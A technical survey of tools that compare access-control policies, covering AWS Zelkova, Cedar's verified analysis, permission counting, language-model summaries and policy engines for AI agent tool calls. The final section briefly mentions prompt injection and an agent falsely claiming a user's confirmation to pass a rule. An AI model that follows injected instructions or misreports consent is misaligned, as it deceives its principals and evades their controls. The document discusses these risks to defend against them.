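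The researchers chose a level of detail for the model between AWS's program and its public documentation. Each line of the model corresponds to a line of the program, and Zelkova handles the details of each policy. They also considered translating the program directly, but it handles about a billion decisions a second and is written for speed, so the resulting formulas would have been hard for both people and solvers to work with. The documentation is easier to read, but its structure differs from the program's, which makes a model based on it hard to test.

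### Testing the model against the real system

A model of this kind is useful only if it makes the same decisions as AWS. Barnett and colleagues tested it against the real program and against a third version they wrote from the public documentation. They generated about 1,500 tests, covering every combination of policy types and, for each policy, the three ways it can respond to a request: permit it, deny it explicitly, or leave it uncovered. They did not use random policies because most of those are meaningless.

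The model and the real program agreed on all of them. The version based on the documentation gave wrong answers in two unusual situations, and AWS has since changed the documentation. One situation involved a denial that applies to everyone except named requesters. Such a denial can interact unexpectedly with a permissions boundary, a separate policy that limits what a user or role can do. AWS now warns customers not to combine the two.

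The tests are good evidence that the model combines policies correctly. They provide little evidence about wildcards and conditions inside a policy, because the researchers relied on Zelkova, which had been in production for seven years, to handle those. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the real program is not public. The exercise was still worthwhile, as the two errors in the documentation show. An administrator who carefully followed the official description to work out the effect of an edit could have reached the wrong answer.

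Amazon uses the tool to review edits to service control policies, which set the maximum permissions for accounts in an organisation. One edit can affect everyone in a department. Before an edit takes effect, an internal tool combines the proposed policy with the policies of the people and programs it governs. It checks that the edit doesn't permit anything that should stay forbidden, and that applications keep the permissions they need, which someone still has to determine. CheckNoNewAccess has no equivalent of the second check.

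The added precision adds little time. In a random sample of one million requests to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, half took no more than 182 milliseconds and 99% took no more than 349. A security team at Amazon had previously used its own code to combine policies and passed the result to Zelkova. On 3,819 of the team's requests, the new tool gave the same answers and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The team switched anyway, partly because of the tests against the real program and partly because it could now include more types of policy. In 2025, the tool was an internal service, and AWS was still building versions for customers.

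### A language designed for comparison

AWS's policy language existed before the tools that analyse it, but AWS could design Cedar, a language for permissions inside applications, together with its analysis. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language designed to express common kinds of policy while ensuring that a program can always compare two policies.

Each Cedar rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`, describes the requester, action and resource it covers, and may add conditions with `when` or `unless`. Cedar permits a request if at least one `permit` rule and no `forbid` rule applies, and denies it otherwise. This is deny-overrides with refusal as the default, so an application never receives "not applicable". Comparing complete sets of rules therefore means comparing which requests they permit.

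Cedar leaves out several features that would make rules harder to analyse:

- Rules cannot contain general loops. They can test whether something belongs to a set or a group, but cannot search through data in other ways.
- Text patterns can use `*` as a wildcard, but not more elaborate notations.
- Rules can compare, add and subtract whole numbers, and multiply them by a constant, but cannot multiply two attributes together.

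If a shop wants to permit orders whose price times quantity is below a limit, the application has to calculate the total and supply it as an attribute.

Unlike Cedar, the widely used policy language Rego lets policy writers define their own ways of combining rules and arranging data in hierarchies. Cutler and colleagues expect an analyser for Rego to be difficult to build because Rego is based on Datalog, for which equivalence is undecidable. This means that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether they give the same results. The result applies to Datalog in general and does not by itself show that equivalence is undecidable for Rego. For Cedar, the comparison is decidable, so in principle an algorithm always reaches an answer, though a particular solver could still run out of time or memory.

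Cutler and colleagues give some evidence that the restrictions are tolerable. They reproduced two example applications from another policy language, but simplified one by allowing each code repository only one owner. They also translated a small collection of AWS policies by hand without much difficulty. The examples are few, and the language's designers chose them.

### Schemas and groups

To analyse Cedar rules, a developer supplies a schema, which lists the types of requester and resource, their attributes, and the actions that apply to each type. A checker uses the schema to find errors, such as a rule that reads a photo's owner when the resource is an application. The symbolic compiler then turns the rules into formulas, separately for each combination of requester type, action and resource type that the schema allows.

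The formula leaves the data unspecified. If photos have owners, for example, it contains a function that gives each photo an owner, and the solver can choose any function that fits the schema. An "equivalent" result therefore holds for all possible owners and group memberships, so it remains true when someone moves a file or joins a team. But the analysis compares only the rules, so it does not detect when reclassifying a file changes who can read it.

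Cedar lets teams contain other teams, but no team may contain itself, directly or through others. A solver not given this rule could accept a case where team A is in team B and team B is in team A, and the comparison would report changed requests that cannot occur. As with ages in Margrave, an environment constraint could rule these out, but one that covers every possible team needs a "for every" statement, which can make the solver run out of time or return "unknown".

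Cedar's compiler adds the constraints only for the teams and other entities that the rules can reach. Let anc(A) stand for all the teams that contain A. For teams A and B, the constraints are:

```
A is not in anc(A)
B is not in anc(B)
if B is in anc(A), then everything in anc(B) is in anc(A)
if A is in anc(B), then everything in anc(A) is in anc(B)
```

If each team contained the other, B would be in anc(A) and A would be in anc(B). By the third line, A would then be in anc(A), which contradicts the first line. The solver can now rule out the loop. Loops among other teams cannot affect the decision, because the rules never refer to those teams.

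### What the Lean proofs cover

Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that the translation is correct, and were still working on a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Torlak reports the completed proofs, which cover the compiler, the part that combines rules into a decision, the constraints on groups, and a step the earlier work lacked, which turns a solver's answer into an example request.

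Turning the solver's answer into realistic data is difficult because the answer gives attributes and groups to infinitely many possible entities, and may contain loops among those that the rules do not reach. In one of Torlak's examples, the solver put a course category called "All" inside itself. The new procedure keeps the solver's choices for the entities that matter, removes all others from their groups, and then produces a finite set of data that a real application could have.

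The main theorem about comparison covers soundness and completeness. According to the documentation of Cedar's proofs, soundness means that if the solver finds no satisfying request, the two sets of rules give the same decision on every valid input that fits the schema. Completeness means that if the solver does find one, some valid input receives different decisions, so the analysis raises no false alarms.

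Torlak proves the correctness of the compiler in two steps. The formula for a rule with the condition `unless { principal.contractor }`, for example, leaves unknown whether the requester is a contractor. The first step shows that filling in this value after the translation gives the same result as filling it in before. The second shows that once no unknowns remain, the translation gives the same result as evaluating the rule directly. Together, they show that the formula agrees with the rule for every possible value. An earlier attempt to prove everything at once ran to about 8,000 lines for only part of the language and was hard to maintain. The final proofs took 505 hours of work, compared with 158 for the programs they cover.

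The guarantee has limits:

**The solver.** The theorems assume that the SMT solver is correct. An error there could produce a false "equivalent".

In production, AWS runs a version of the analysis written in Rust, which it tests every day against the Lean version on random inputs. These tests can reveal differences between the two versions but cannot prove that there are none. Similar tests of the rest of Cedar had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* claims that the proofs ensure that results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production", which is more than the theorems prove.

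When Cedar decides a request, it can also report which rules were responsible and which ended in an error. According to the documentation of Cedar's compiler, the proofs cover only the decision. Cedar may therefore report different responsible rules or errors for two equivalent sets of rules.

The theorems apply only if the application supplies a record for everything that the rules and the request mention. This can matter because Cedar ignores any rule that ends in an error (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). Suppose a university lets everyone except contractors view a timetable. One version of the policy permits everyone and has a separate rule that forbids contractors. The other has a single rule that permits everyone `unless` they are contractors. The two are equivalent when the data is complete. If the requester's record is missing, the test for "contractor" ends in an error. Cedar then ignores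 the `forbid` rule in the first version and permits the request, but in the second it ignores the only `permit` rule and denies the request. Under the OASIS draft's deny-overrides, by contrast, the error in the first version would lead a deny-biased system to refuse access.

### A tidier rewrite that locks out owners

AWS released the compiler with a command-line tool that compares two sets of Cedar rules. The tool's main example is a photo-sharing application with one long rule, which lets people view and comment on their own photos, and on anyone's PNG or JPEG files that are not private. A developer splits this rule into three to make it easier to read. The first permits owners to view and comment on their photos, the second permits everyone to view and comment on PNG and JPEG files, and the third forbids both actions on private photos.

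Each of the new rules sounds like part of the old one. But the old rule applied the restriction on private photos only to other people's access, whereas a `forbid` rule overrides every permission, including the owner's. Write *o* for "the requester owns the photo", *i* for "it is a PNG or JPEG file" and *p* for "it is private":

```
old rule  = o OR (i AND NOT p)
new rules = (o OR i) AND NOT p
```

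For photos that are not private, both formulas reduce to "o OR i". For private ones, the old formula reduces to "o" and the new one is always false. The only change is therefore that owners lose access to their private photos:

| Photo | Requester | Old rule | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public PNG or JPEG | owner | permit | permit |
| Public PNG or JPEG | someone else | permit | permit |
| Public, other format | owner | permit | permit |
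| Public, other format | someone else | deny | deny |
| Private, any format | owner | permit | **deny** |
| Private, any format | someone else | deny | deny |

The tool does not produce this table. It gives one line for each combination of requester type, action and resource type:

| Requester type | Action | Resource type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | view | Photo | Less permissive |
| User | comment | Photo | Less permissive |

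The possible statuses are Zelkova's four verdicts. To correct the mistake, the developer deletes the `forbid` rule and adds `unless { resource.private }` to the rule for PNG and JPEG files. The restriction then applies only to that rule, and the formula is again "o OR (i AND NOT p)". A second comparison reports "equivalent" on both lines.

The result "less permissive" is a useful warning here because the developer intended the rewrite to change nothing, so any result except "equivalent" indicates a mistake. A check that looked only for new access would have missed the error.

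Splitting the result by type can also separate effects that a single verdict would combine. If an edit let users comment on more photos but view fewer, Zelkova would return "incomparable", while Cedar's table would show "more permissive" on one line and "less permissive" on the other. But the table does not distinguish between members of a type, so an edit that hid one photo from one user would produce the same "less permissive" result as one that hid every photo from everyone but its owner.

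Whether two versions are equivalent also depends on the schema. Cutler and colleagues describe a code-hosting application with two rules, one for writing to a repository and another for sorting its reported problems. A developer replaces them with a single rule that lists both actions. This changes nothing if neither action has others grouped under it. If the schema places a further action under "write", the combined rule permits that action too, because Cedar's `in` includes everything in a group, whereas the old rules' `==` required an exact match. A comparison using the current schema would catch this, but an "equivalent" result from before the schema changed would no longer be reliable. Across three example applications, comparisons of correct and faulty rewrites of this kind took a median of 45 to 134 milliseconds.

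Besides assigning a status, Cedar's analysis can return an example of access that an edit changes. In another case from Cutler and colleagues, one rule in a to-do application lets everyone create lists and see the lists they own, and a second rule forbids interns to create any. A developer moves the exception into the first rule but accidentally applies it to viewing as well as creating. The analysis returns an intern called Aaron who can no longer see his own lists, along with the teams and records that lead to this result. The Rust library that Cedar (2025) published that November also returns such examples. For the photo application, an example with one private photo and its owner would have been enough to show the developer what the table's two lines left out.

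## 2020 to 2026: making the changed requests readable

Even a correct set of changed requests can leave an administrator unsure what an edit does. A single wildcard can make the set infinite, so a tool can't list every request. Margrave printed rows of digits, and AWS's CheckNoNewAccess reports only PASS or FAIL. Since 2020, researchers have developed more readable forms: a short list of who has access, a count, and a pattern simplified by a language model.

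A small edit shows how much these forms differ. Suppose a university keeps past exam papers in a folder called `exams/`, under three rules that it combines by deny-overrides:

1. Permit requests from the campus network or the library network.
2. Permit requests from members of a partner college.
3. Deny requests from the library network unless the requester belongs to the university.

An administrator deletes the third rule, so anyone in the library can now read the papers. To make the requests countable, suppose there are 100 networks and every requester belongs to exactly one of 1,000 organisations.

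| Form | Result for this edit |
|---|---|
| Verdict | more permissive |
| Example request | a member of the partner college reads `exams/2019.pdf` from the library network |
| Count | 999 newly permitted combinations of network and organisation |
| Who has access | "library network and university" becomes "library network" |
| Pattern of file names | `exams/*` |

All five results are correct, but the example request is misleading. A solver may return any request that satisfies the formula, and this one looks harmless because members of the college could already read the papers from every other network. The remaining 998 combinations involve people from neither institution. SecGuru avoided this problem by widening each example into a block of neighbouring packets, but that method doesn't work for organisations because they have no numerical order.

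### A short list of who has access

The three rules follow an example from *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (2020), in which Backes, Berrueco and colleagues explained the method behind AWS's IAM Access Analyzer. The university names replace their network and customer identifiers. They argued that customers struggle to answer "is this policy correct?" and that a tool should instead tell them who has access. The tool gives them a list of "findings", such as "requests from the campus network". The list must cover every request that the policy permits, and it should be as specific and as short as possible. "Everybody has access" would cover any policy, but it is useful only if everybody does have access.

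Listing individual requests is hopeless, since AWS alone has 10¹² possible account numbers. The method therefore takes its candidate statements from the policy itself. It collects the values that the rules mention and treats all other values of the same attribute as one group. The policy cannot distinguish between two networks that it never mentions, so one answer holds for both. Before the edit, the university's policy names two networks and two organisations, which gives nine combinations:

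| Network | University | Partner college | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | permit | permit | permit |
| Library | permit | deny | deny |
| Any other | deny | permit | deny |

Reporting each permitted combination would produce five findings, which is more than necessary because "campus network" describes the whole first row. Stratified abstraction finds the shorter list by starting with the broadest statement. For each statement, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy permits a request that fits the statement but none of the narrower ones. If so, the statement becomes a finding. If not, the method replaces it with narrower statements, leaving out any that an existing finding already covers.

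1. *Any network, any organisation.* The policy permits nothing from an unnamed network by an unnamed organisation, so the method narrows this to the next four statements.
2. *Campus network.* The policy permits requests from unnamed organisations here, so this is a finding.
3. *Library network.* Rule 3 denies unnamed organisations, so the method narrows the statement.
4. *University.* The policy permits nothing to university members on unnamed networks, so the method narrows this statement too.
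5. *Partner college.* Rule 2 permits its members on unnamed networks, so this is a finding.
6. *Library network and university.* The policy permits this, and nothing narrower exists, so this is the last finding.

The method used six of a possible nine questions and found three statements: "campus network", "partner college", and "library network and university". The list no longer includes the denial, so the reader does not have to work out which permissions it cancels.

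An administrator who accepts every finding can be sure that the policy permits nothing unacceptable. However, a finding may also cover requests that the policy denies. The "Partner college" finding includes college members in the library, whom rule 3 denies. Backes and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but it matters when comparing versions. Suppose the administrator extends rule 3's exception to the partner college. College members can now read the papers in the library, but the method returns the same three findings. Comparing the findings for the two versions would therefore miss new access that Zelkova would detect by comparing the policies directly.

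Deleting rule 3 changes the list, because "library network" replaces "library network and university". Access Analyzer repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes and marks findings that no longer apply as resolved. Users can archive findings about access they consider intended, which makes new findings stand out. Because the analysis runs after the edit, someone could use the new access before anybody reads the finding.

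Backes and colleagues took a random sample of 1,387 policies in use and excluded those with fewer than ten possible findings. Only 165 remained, so nearly nine in ten policies were already fairly simple. For 64% of the 165, the list contained at most a fifth of the possible findings. Each finding took less than 430 milliseconds to compute, except for one policy, whose findings averaged about 2.3 seconds. The researchers did not measure whether people understood the lists.

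### Counting the changed requests

Zelkova's verdict does not show how much access an edit grants. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by counting the requests that only one version permits. The method passes Zelkova's formulas for new and lost access to a model counter, a solver that computes how many requests satisfy a formula. Since names can be arbitrarily long, the user has to set a maximum length.

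The model counter builds a finite automaton that accepts exactly the changed requests, then counts the paths through it. Let N(s, k) be the number of strings of k characters that lead from state s to an accepting state. N(s, 0) is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For longer strings,

N(s, k) = sum of N(t, k − 1) over every character, where t is the state to which that character leads from s.

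The work therefore depends on the size of the automaton and the maximum length, and hardly at all on the number of requests. For the pattern `exams/*`, where `*` stands for up to three characters from an alphabet of 66, the count is 1 + 66 + 66² + 66³ = 291,919.

Using an ordinary solver to find requests one at a time is far slower than using a model counter. In one test by Eiers and colleagues, Z3 found 3,446 of about 130,000 requests within its 20-minute limit, while the model counter finished within a second.

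In *Quacky*, a companion paper on their tool, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) generated 64 altered versions of an AWS policy. Sixty were more permissive than the original, and a verdict of "more permissive" would not distinguish between them. The tool showed that they permitted between 2 and 22 additional actions. These numbers are easy to interpret because AWS has a fixed list of actions. Counts of whole requests are much harder to interpret.

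**Requests of unequal importance.** In December 2021, AWS extended a policy for its own customer-support systems and accidentally included `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read stored files. A bot noticed the change and published it, people objected, and AWS removed the permission. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests that simplified versions of the policy permit:

| Version | Actions | Requests |
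|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| After the edit | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

They present this as a success for counting and write that the reading permission raised the total by "almost an order of magnitude", but by their own figures the increase was about 25%. The 22 new actions that AWS kept had multiplied the total by about 4 × 10⁶⁶. An administrator who looked at the count after the edit would have seen an enormous increase with or without the mistake, and could not have used the count to identify the one action that alarmed people.

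**Wildcards that dominate the count.** Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan (2023), in *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud*, give the counts for three patterns, with names of up to 30 characters and 256 possible values for each character:

| Pattern | Names it matches |
|---|---|
| `backend/*` | 9.6 × 10⁵² |
| `backend/logs/user*` | 2.0 × 10³¹ |
| `backend/logs/user?????` | 1.1 × 10¹² |

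The first pattern leaves room for 22 more characters, the second for 13, and the third for exactly 5. The counts reflect little besides these lengths. If the maximum length rose from 30 to 31, the first two counts would grow 256-fold and the third would stay the same, although no policy had changed. The counts would also be the same whether the folder held a dozen files or a million. If an edit added one named file, say `payroll`, to a policy that already permits `backend/*`, the total would rise by one, which is too small a change to notice next to 10⁵².

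The 2023 paper's program tightens a policy until the count falls below a maximum, while still permitting the requests that the administrator has listed as necessary. The list is needed because a policy that permits nothing would satisfy any maximum. But the limit favours patterns with fewer unspecified characters, regardless of what the files contain.

An organisation can make the counts more meaningful by giving the tool a list of its actual files or users as an environment constraint, an option Eiers and colleagues mention in 2022. The tool then counts real files instead of possible names. The result holds only for the files that exist at the time, while a wildcard also covers files created later.

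*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes Amazon's check for public access, which counts only internet addresses. The check first removes the parts of a policy that apply only to trusted parties, such as a specific AWS account. It then tests whether the rest permits requests from more than 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) addresses. In the paper's example, one statement permits a user called Alice to connect from addresses beginning with 14 or 15, another permits Bob to connect from addresses beginning with 20 or 21, and a third denies requests from all addresses beginning with 14.

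The policy treats every address within each of three groups alike, so the solver needs to test only one address per group:

| Addresses beginning with | Can any request succeed? | Size of group |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | no | 2²⁴ |
| 15 | yes | 2²⁴ |
| 20 or 21 | yes | 2²⁵ |

The permitted groups add up to about 50 million addresses, so the policy is public. A single solver query performs the tests and the addition. The query took less than three seconds for 99.999% of 700,000 policies.

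Counting works better for internet addresses than for requests, because the number of addresses is fixed and one unknown address is about as worrying as another. When used to review edits, however, the check shows only whether a policy has crossed the limit, so an edit that raised the number of addresses from a thousand to ten million would still leave the policy "not public".

### Patterns that a language model shortens

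Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, describe PolicySummarizer, a tool that shows which resources an edit affects. It runs the following procedure once for new access and once for lost access:

1. It builds the automaton for the changed requests, as Quacky does.
2. It discards the requester, the action and the circumstances, and keeps only the names of the resources.
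3. It converts the automaton into a regular expression by removing the states one at a time. The expression is exact but often unreadable. For a policy that publishes a musician's songs and lyrics, it had more than 4,000 characters.
4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments, rewrites the expression in a shorter form. For the musician, two short patterns were enough, one for the songs and one for the lyrics.
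5. The tool checks the rewrite by counting. If A is the set of names that match the exact expression and B the set that match the short one, their similarity is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If the similarity falls below a threshold that the user has chosen, the tool shows the long expression instead.

The researchers had reason not to rely on a language model alone to read the policies. They gave several models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy permitted. The reasoning models predicted only 59% to 68% of the decisions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These models included Grok 3, from early 2025. Newer models may do better, but without a check the administrator would still not know which answers to trust.

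A second experiment shows how unrepresentative example requests can be. When the language model inferred a pattern from 1,000 examples that Z3 had found, the average similarity to the exact set was 0.32. With 1,000 names drawn at random from the exact expression, it was 0.89. Solvers return any answer that satisfies the constraints, so even a large number of their answers may not represent the whole set.

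Vatsa and colleagues also tested the tool on 546 pairs of policies, each with an original and an altered version. For access that only the altered version permits, the average similarity was 0.89. Of 340 short expressions, 298 matched the exact set perfectly, but 25 scored zero. The check catches these 25 failures, but the administrator then has to read the long expression. The solver ran out of time on another 26 pairs and produced no result for them.

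The check has the same weakness as counting. Suppose an edit newly permits everything in `exams/*` and the single file `payroll`, and the language model shortens this to `exams/*`. If names can have up to 20 characters after `exams/`, from an alphabet of 66, the omission lowers the similarity by less than one part in 10³⁶. A threshold of 0.99 would accept this summary even though it leaves out the most sensitive file. For high-assurance reviews, Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of exactly 1, which would reject it.

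Even a perfect score covers only resource names up to a maximum length, which was 100 characters for the AWS policies. For the library edit, the tool would correctly return `exams/*` but omit the important fact of who can now read those files. The researchers say the same method could extend to requesters, actions and conditions.

### Testing the summaries on people

Vatsa and colleagues asked 41 volunteers, including graduate students and software engineers, to act as security auditors. The volunteers rated their experience with AWS permissions at about 3 out of 5 on average. In the first task, they examined one policy in which several restrictive statements surrounded a broad wildcard that gave access to every storage folder. In the second, they compared two versions of a policy and listed which paths had become accessible and which had become inaccessible. Everyone did each task first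 with the raw policy text and then with PolicySummarizer.

| Question | Correct with raw text | Correct with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy permits | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Name a permitted path outside the reports folder | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| List the added paths | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| List the removed paths | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

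The mean time for the change review fell from 185.8 seconds with the raw text to 105.7 seconds with the summaries, and 36 of the 41 participants preferred the summaries. The times are weak evidence because participants used the summaries second, after they had already studied the same policies. The researchers chose this order because the summaries would have revealed the answers to the raw-text questions.

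Practice could also have improved the accuracy. The researchers estimated its effect by assuming that it explained all of the improvement on the second question, where wrong answers fell from 12 to 6. At that rate, practice would have raised the number of correct answers on removed paths from 16 to about 28, well short of the observed 38. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on people learning equally fast on every question. A control group that read the raw text twice would have shown how much practice helped.

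The answers to the second question also show that people can understand a summary without being able to apply it. All 41 participants correctly listed what the policy permitted when they had the summary, but six could not name one path outside the reports folder.

The results of the change review need more caution because the two versions were equivalent. One reworded the other, so the correct answer to both questions was "none". More than half of the participants found nonexistent changes in the raw text, which is strong evidence that people cannot reliably compare policies by reading them. But the researchers acknowledge that Zelkova's one-word verdict, "equivalent", would have helped just as much. According to the published algorithm, PolicySummarizer also stops as soon as it finds that a set is empty, before it uses the language model. The task therefore does not show whether people understand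 a shortened description of a real change.

The study also leaves open whether a reviewer would spot one dangerous path in a list of intended ones, or whether a summary that looks authoritative would make people approve edits too readily. Testing this would require pairs of policies with real differences, some of them harmful, and participants who know what each edit was meant to do.

### Choosing between an example, a count and a summary

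The best way to present the changed requests depends on what the administrator meant to do. If an edit should change no decisions, such as a wording cleanup, one example of a changed request is enough to show that it failed. The administrator can easily verify the example by sending the same request to a test system.

If an edit is meant to grant access, a single example of a changed request may show only an intended change. In the 2005 grades policy, four of the eight changed requests involved the external grades that teaching assistants should not have touched, so an example picked at random would have revealed the mistake only half the time. The administrator needs a summary that covers every changed request. A count can then help show how much each part of the summary covers, provided that it counts real people or files.

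These forms also work better together. Stratified abstraction accepts any formula over requests, so a tool could apply it to the formula for new access instead of each policy separately. If the administrator had extended rule 3's exception to the partner college, this would return "library network and partner college", the change that comparing the two lists missed. For the deleted rule, it would return "library network". To reach that finding, the solver must produce a newly permitted request from an organisation the policies never mention, so the example would be a stranger reading exam papers in the library, not a member of the college.

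## AI instructions written as enforceable rules

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as an email service or a customer database. The agent uses a tool by sending a tool call, a structured message that names the tool and supplies its inputs. If every tool call must pass through a policy engine, a separate program that permits or denies it under written rules, then the tool call is an access request and the agent is the requester. The person or organisation whose instructions the agent follows is its principal, although Cedar's code uses "principal" for the requester. When the principal changes an instruction and someone translates the change into rules, policy comparison can compute which tool calls now receive a different decision.

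### An email assistant

Suppose an assistant may send a message if the recipient is inside the company or the user has confirmed the message. The principal grows tired of confirming routine mail and adds: "You may email clients directly." In Cedar, the old rule and the added one look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"sendEmail", resource)
when { context.inside || context.confirmed };

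permit (principal, action == Action::"sendEmail", resource)
when { context.client };
```

Five yes/no attributes describe a message: whether the recipient is inside the company, whether the recipient is a client, whether the user has confirmed, whether there is an attachment, and whether the attachment is confidential. That gives 32 combinations. Only an attachment can be confidential, which rules out eight of them and leaves 24 possible requests. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, so the two versions are:

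```
old = inside OR confirmed
new = inside OR confirmed OR client
```

They differ only when the recipient is a client outside the company and the user has not confirmed. Three of the 24 requests fit that description:

| Recipient | Confirmed | Attachment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside client | no | none | deny | permit |
| Outside client | no | ordinary | deny | permit |
| Outside client | no | confidential | deny | **permit** |

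The principal wanted the first two changes and probably not the third. Neither instruction mentions attachments. The original protected confidential files only as a side effect of requiring confirmation for every message leaving the company, and the amendment removes that protection for emails to clients. After seeing the third row, the principal can narrow the amendment to "You may email clients directly unless the attachment is confidential." The second rule then gains the clause `unless { context.confidential }`, and a new comparison with the original shows only the first two rows.

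Keeping the broad permission and adding "Never send confidential attachments to clients" would have caused a new problem. The natural translation of that sentence is a `forbid` rule, which in Cedar overrides every permission. The comparison with the original then shows the two intended changes and three requests that lose access. Two of the three involve a recipient who is both a client and inside the company, and an environment constraint can exclude them if no such person exists. The third is a request to send a confidential attachment that the user has confirmed, which the original allowed.

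The table is easy to read partly because somebody chose the right attributes. The old rule and the amendment test only three of the five. Margrave's decision diagram would drop the two that concern attachments and give the single line "outside, client, unconfirmed". That line correctly covers all three requests but doesn't mention confidential files. A solver that returns one example request could return any of the three. To produce the third row, a tool has to split the result by attributes that the rules don't test, and someone has to specify which attributes matter. This is still easier than writing a requirement for each edit, since one list of sensitive attributes can be reused for every later amendment.

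### Policy engines for tool calls

AWS sells a policy engine of this kind as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the engine left its trial stage in March 2026. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against Cedar rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why the check belongs outside the language model. Hostile text in a web page or an email can make a model ignore its instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, but it cannot alter a rule that a separate program evaluates.

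How much protection this gives depends on where the attributes come from. AWS distinguishes facts in the user's login token, which the model cannot change, from the inputs to a tool call, which the model writes. For the email assistant, the gateway's operator could look up the recipient's address in a client list, and the email application could record the user's confirmation. If the assistant supplied "confirmed" as an input, it could satisfy the rule by wrongly claiming the user had agreed.

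The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always deny. The first rule that permits some use of a tool makes it appear in the agent's list, so an amendment can affect what the agent attempts as well as what it may do.

Administrators can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate. AgentCore then checks the translation in two stages:

- It derives a schema from the descriptions of the tools and confirms that the rules refer only to tools and inputs that exist.
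- It uses Cedar's analysis to look for rules that permit everything, permit nothing, or contain impossible conditions, such as a customer who is in both the gold and the platinum tier.

When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, a further check looks for conflicts across the whole set. According to AWS's *PolicyGeneration*, the service returns one or more candidate translations with its findings and keeps them for a week. Administrators can set whether a finding blocks the policy or has no effect. The AWS user guide leaves it to the user to verify that the rules match the requirements.

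The rule about clients should pass all these checks because it refers to real inputs, permits some messages but not others, and conflicts with nothing. The mistake shows up only in a comparison with the previous version. AWS offers this kind of comparison through Cedar's open-source command-line tool.

AWS illustrates the comparison with a shop whose agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. Limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items now qualify for the discount, even though adding a condition looks like a restriction. The tool reports "More permissive" for discounts, as it would for both the careless email amendment and the narrowed one.

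AWS argues that organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". Cedar's analysis can prove what the rules do, but whether they match what the principal intended depends on how the instructions were translated into rules.

### Testing whether the translation is right

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, add a second language model to check whether the Cedar rules match the original text. The researchers work at Sondera, which also publishes software for enforcing such rules on agents. They tested the method on a medical-records benchmark with a policy of 88 rules. Other researchers had drafted that policy with a language model and programmed 23 of its rules by hand.

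Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of medical agents through the translated rules. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to write to a record. They take the high rate as evidence that the translation covers more of the policy than the hand-written version did. But the result gives little evidence that the translation is accurate, because a single rule forbidding all writing would have blocked all 259 runs, and the experiment did not measure whether agents could still do their work. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that developers tend to switch the protection off when rules are too narrow.

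A better test needs an independent statement of what the rules should permit. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a system that constructs such a statement before it writes any policy. Two of them had also worked on PolicySummarizer. Their system, AutoCedar, proceeds as follows:

1. A program splits the document into sentences and gives each one a tag that every later step cites.
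2. A language model proposes the vocabulary, meaning the types, attributes and actions that the rules may use. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves each item.
3. The model proposes an "intent map". For each action, the map lists the separate ways to obtain permission, the conditions of each, and any restrictions that apply to all of them.
4. The model translates each condition into a small piece of Cedar, and the reviewer approves it next to the sentence it came from.
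5. AutoCedar calculates a set of floors and ceilings from the approved pieces. A floor contains requests that the final policy must permit, and a ceiling is the most it may permit.
6. The model writes the policy, and Cedar's compiler checks it against every floor and ceiling. If a check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy and usually receives an example request. It has 20 attempts by default.

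For the email assistant, the third step would settle whether "You may email clients directly" adds a third way to send a message or adds a condition to an existing way, so that the assistant may write without confirmation only to colleagues who are also clients. Under the first reading, the narrowed amendment gives the floor "client AND NOT confidential".

If the document lists every way to obtain permission, the ceiling is the floors joined by "or", so the policy must permit exactly the requests that meet at least one floor. If the list is incomplete, only the general restrictions limit what the policy may permit, and the model may permit or deny any request the document leaves open. Two runs of the model could decide these requests differently, so comparing the old and new rules can still reveal changes that no sentence in the document required.

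The links from sentences to rules reduce the work needed to make corrections. If the reviewer decides that "clients" should mean only the user's own clients, AutoCedar withdraws its approval of that condition and sends only the affected sentence back to the model. The other approvals stand, and the system recalculates the floors and ceilings before checking the new policy. AutoCedar can currently resume work only on a document it has already indexed, so it must treat a changed requirement as a correction to that document.

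The evaluation tested writing rules separately from working out what the rules should require. When the researchers supplied the schema and the target, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks with each of two language models. It was less reliable when it had to work out the target from ordinary prose. Of 200 cases with a reference policy, AutoCedar's policy matched the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish.

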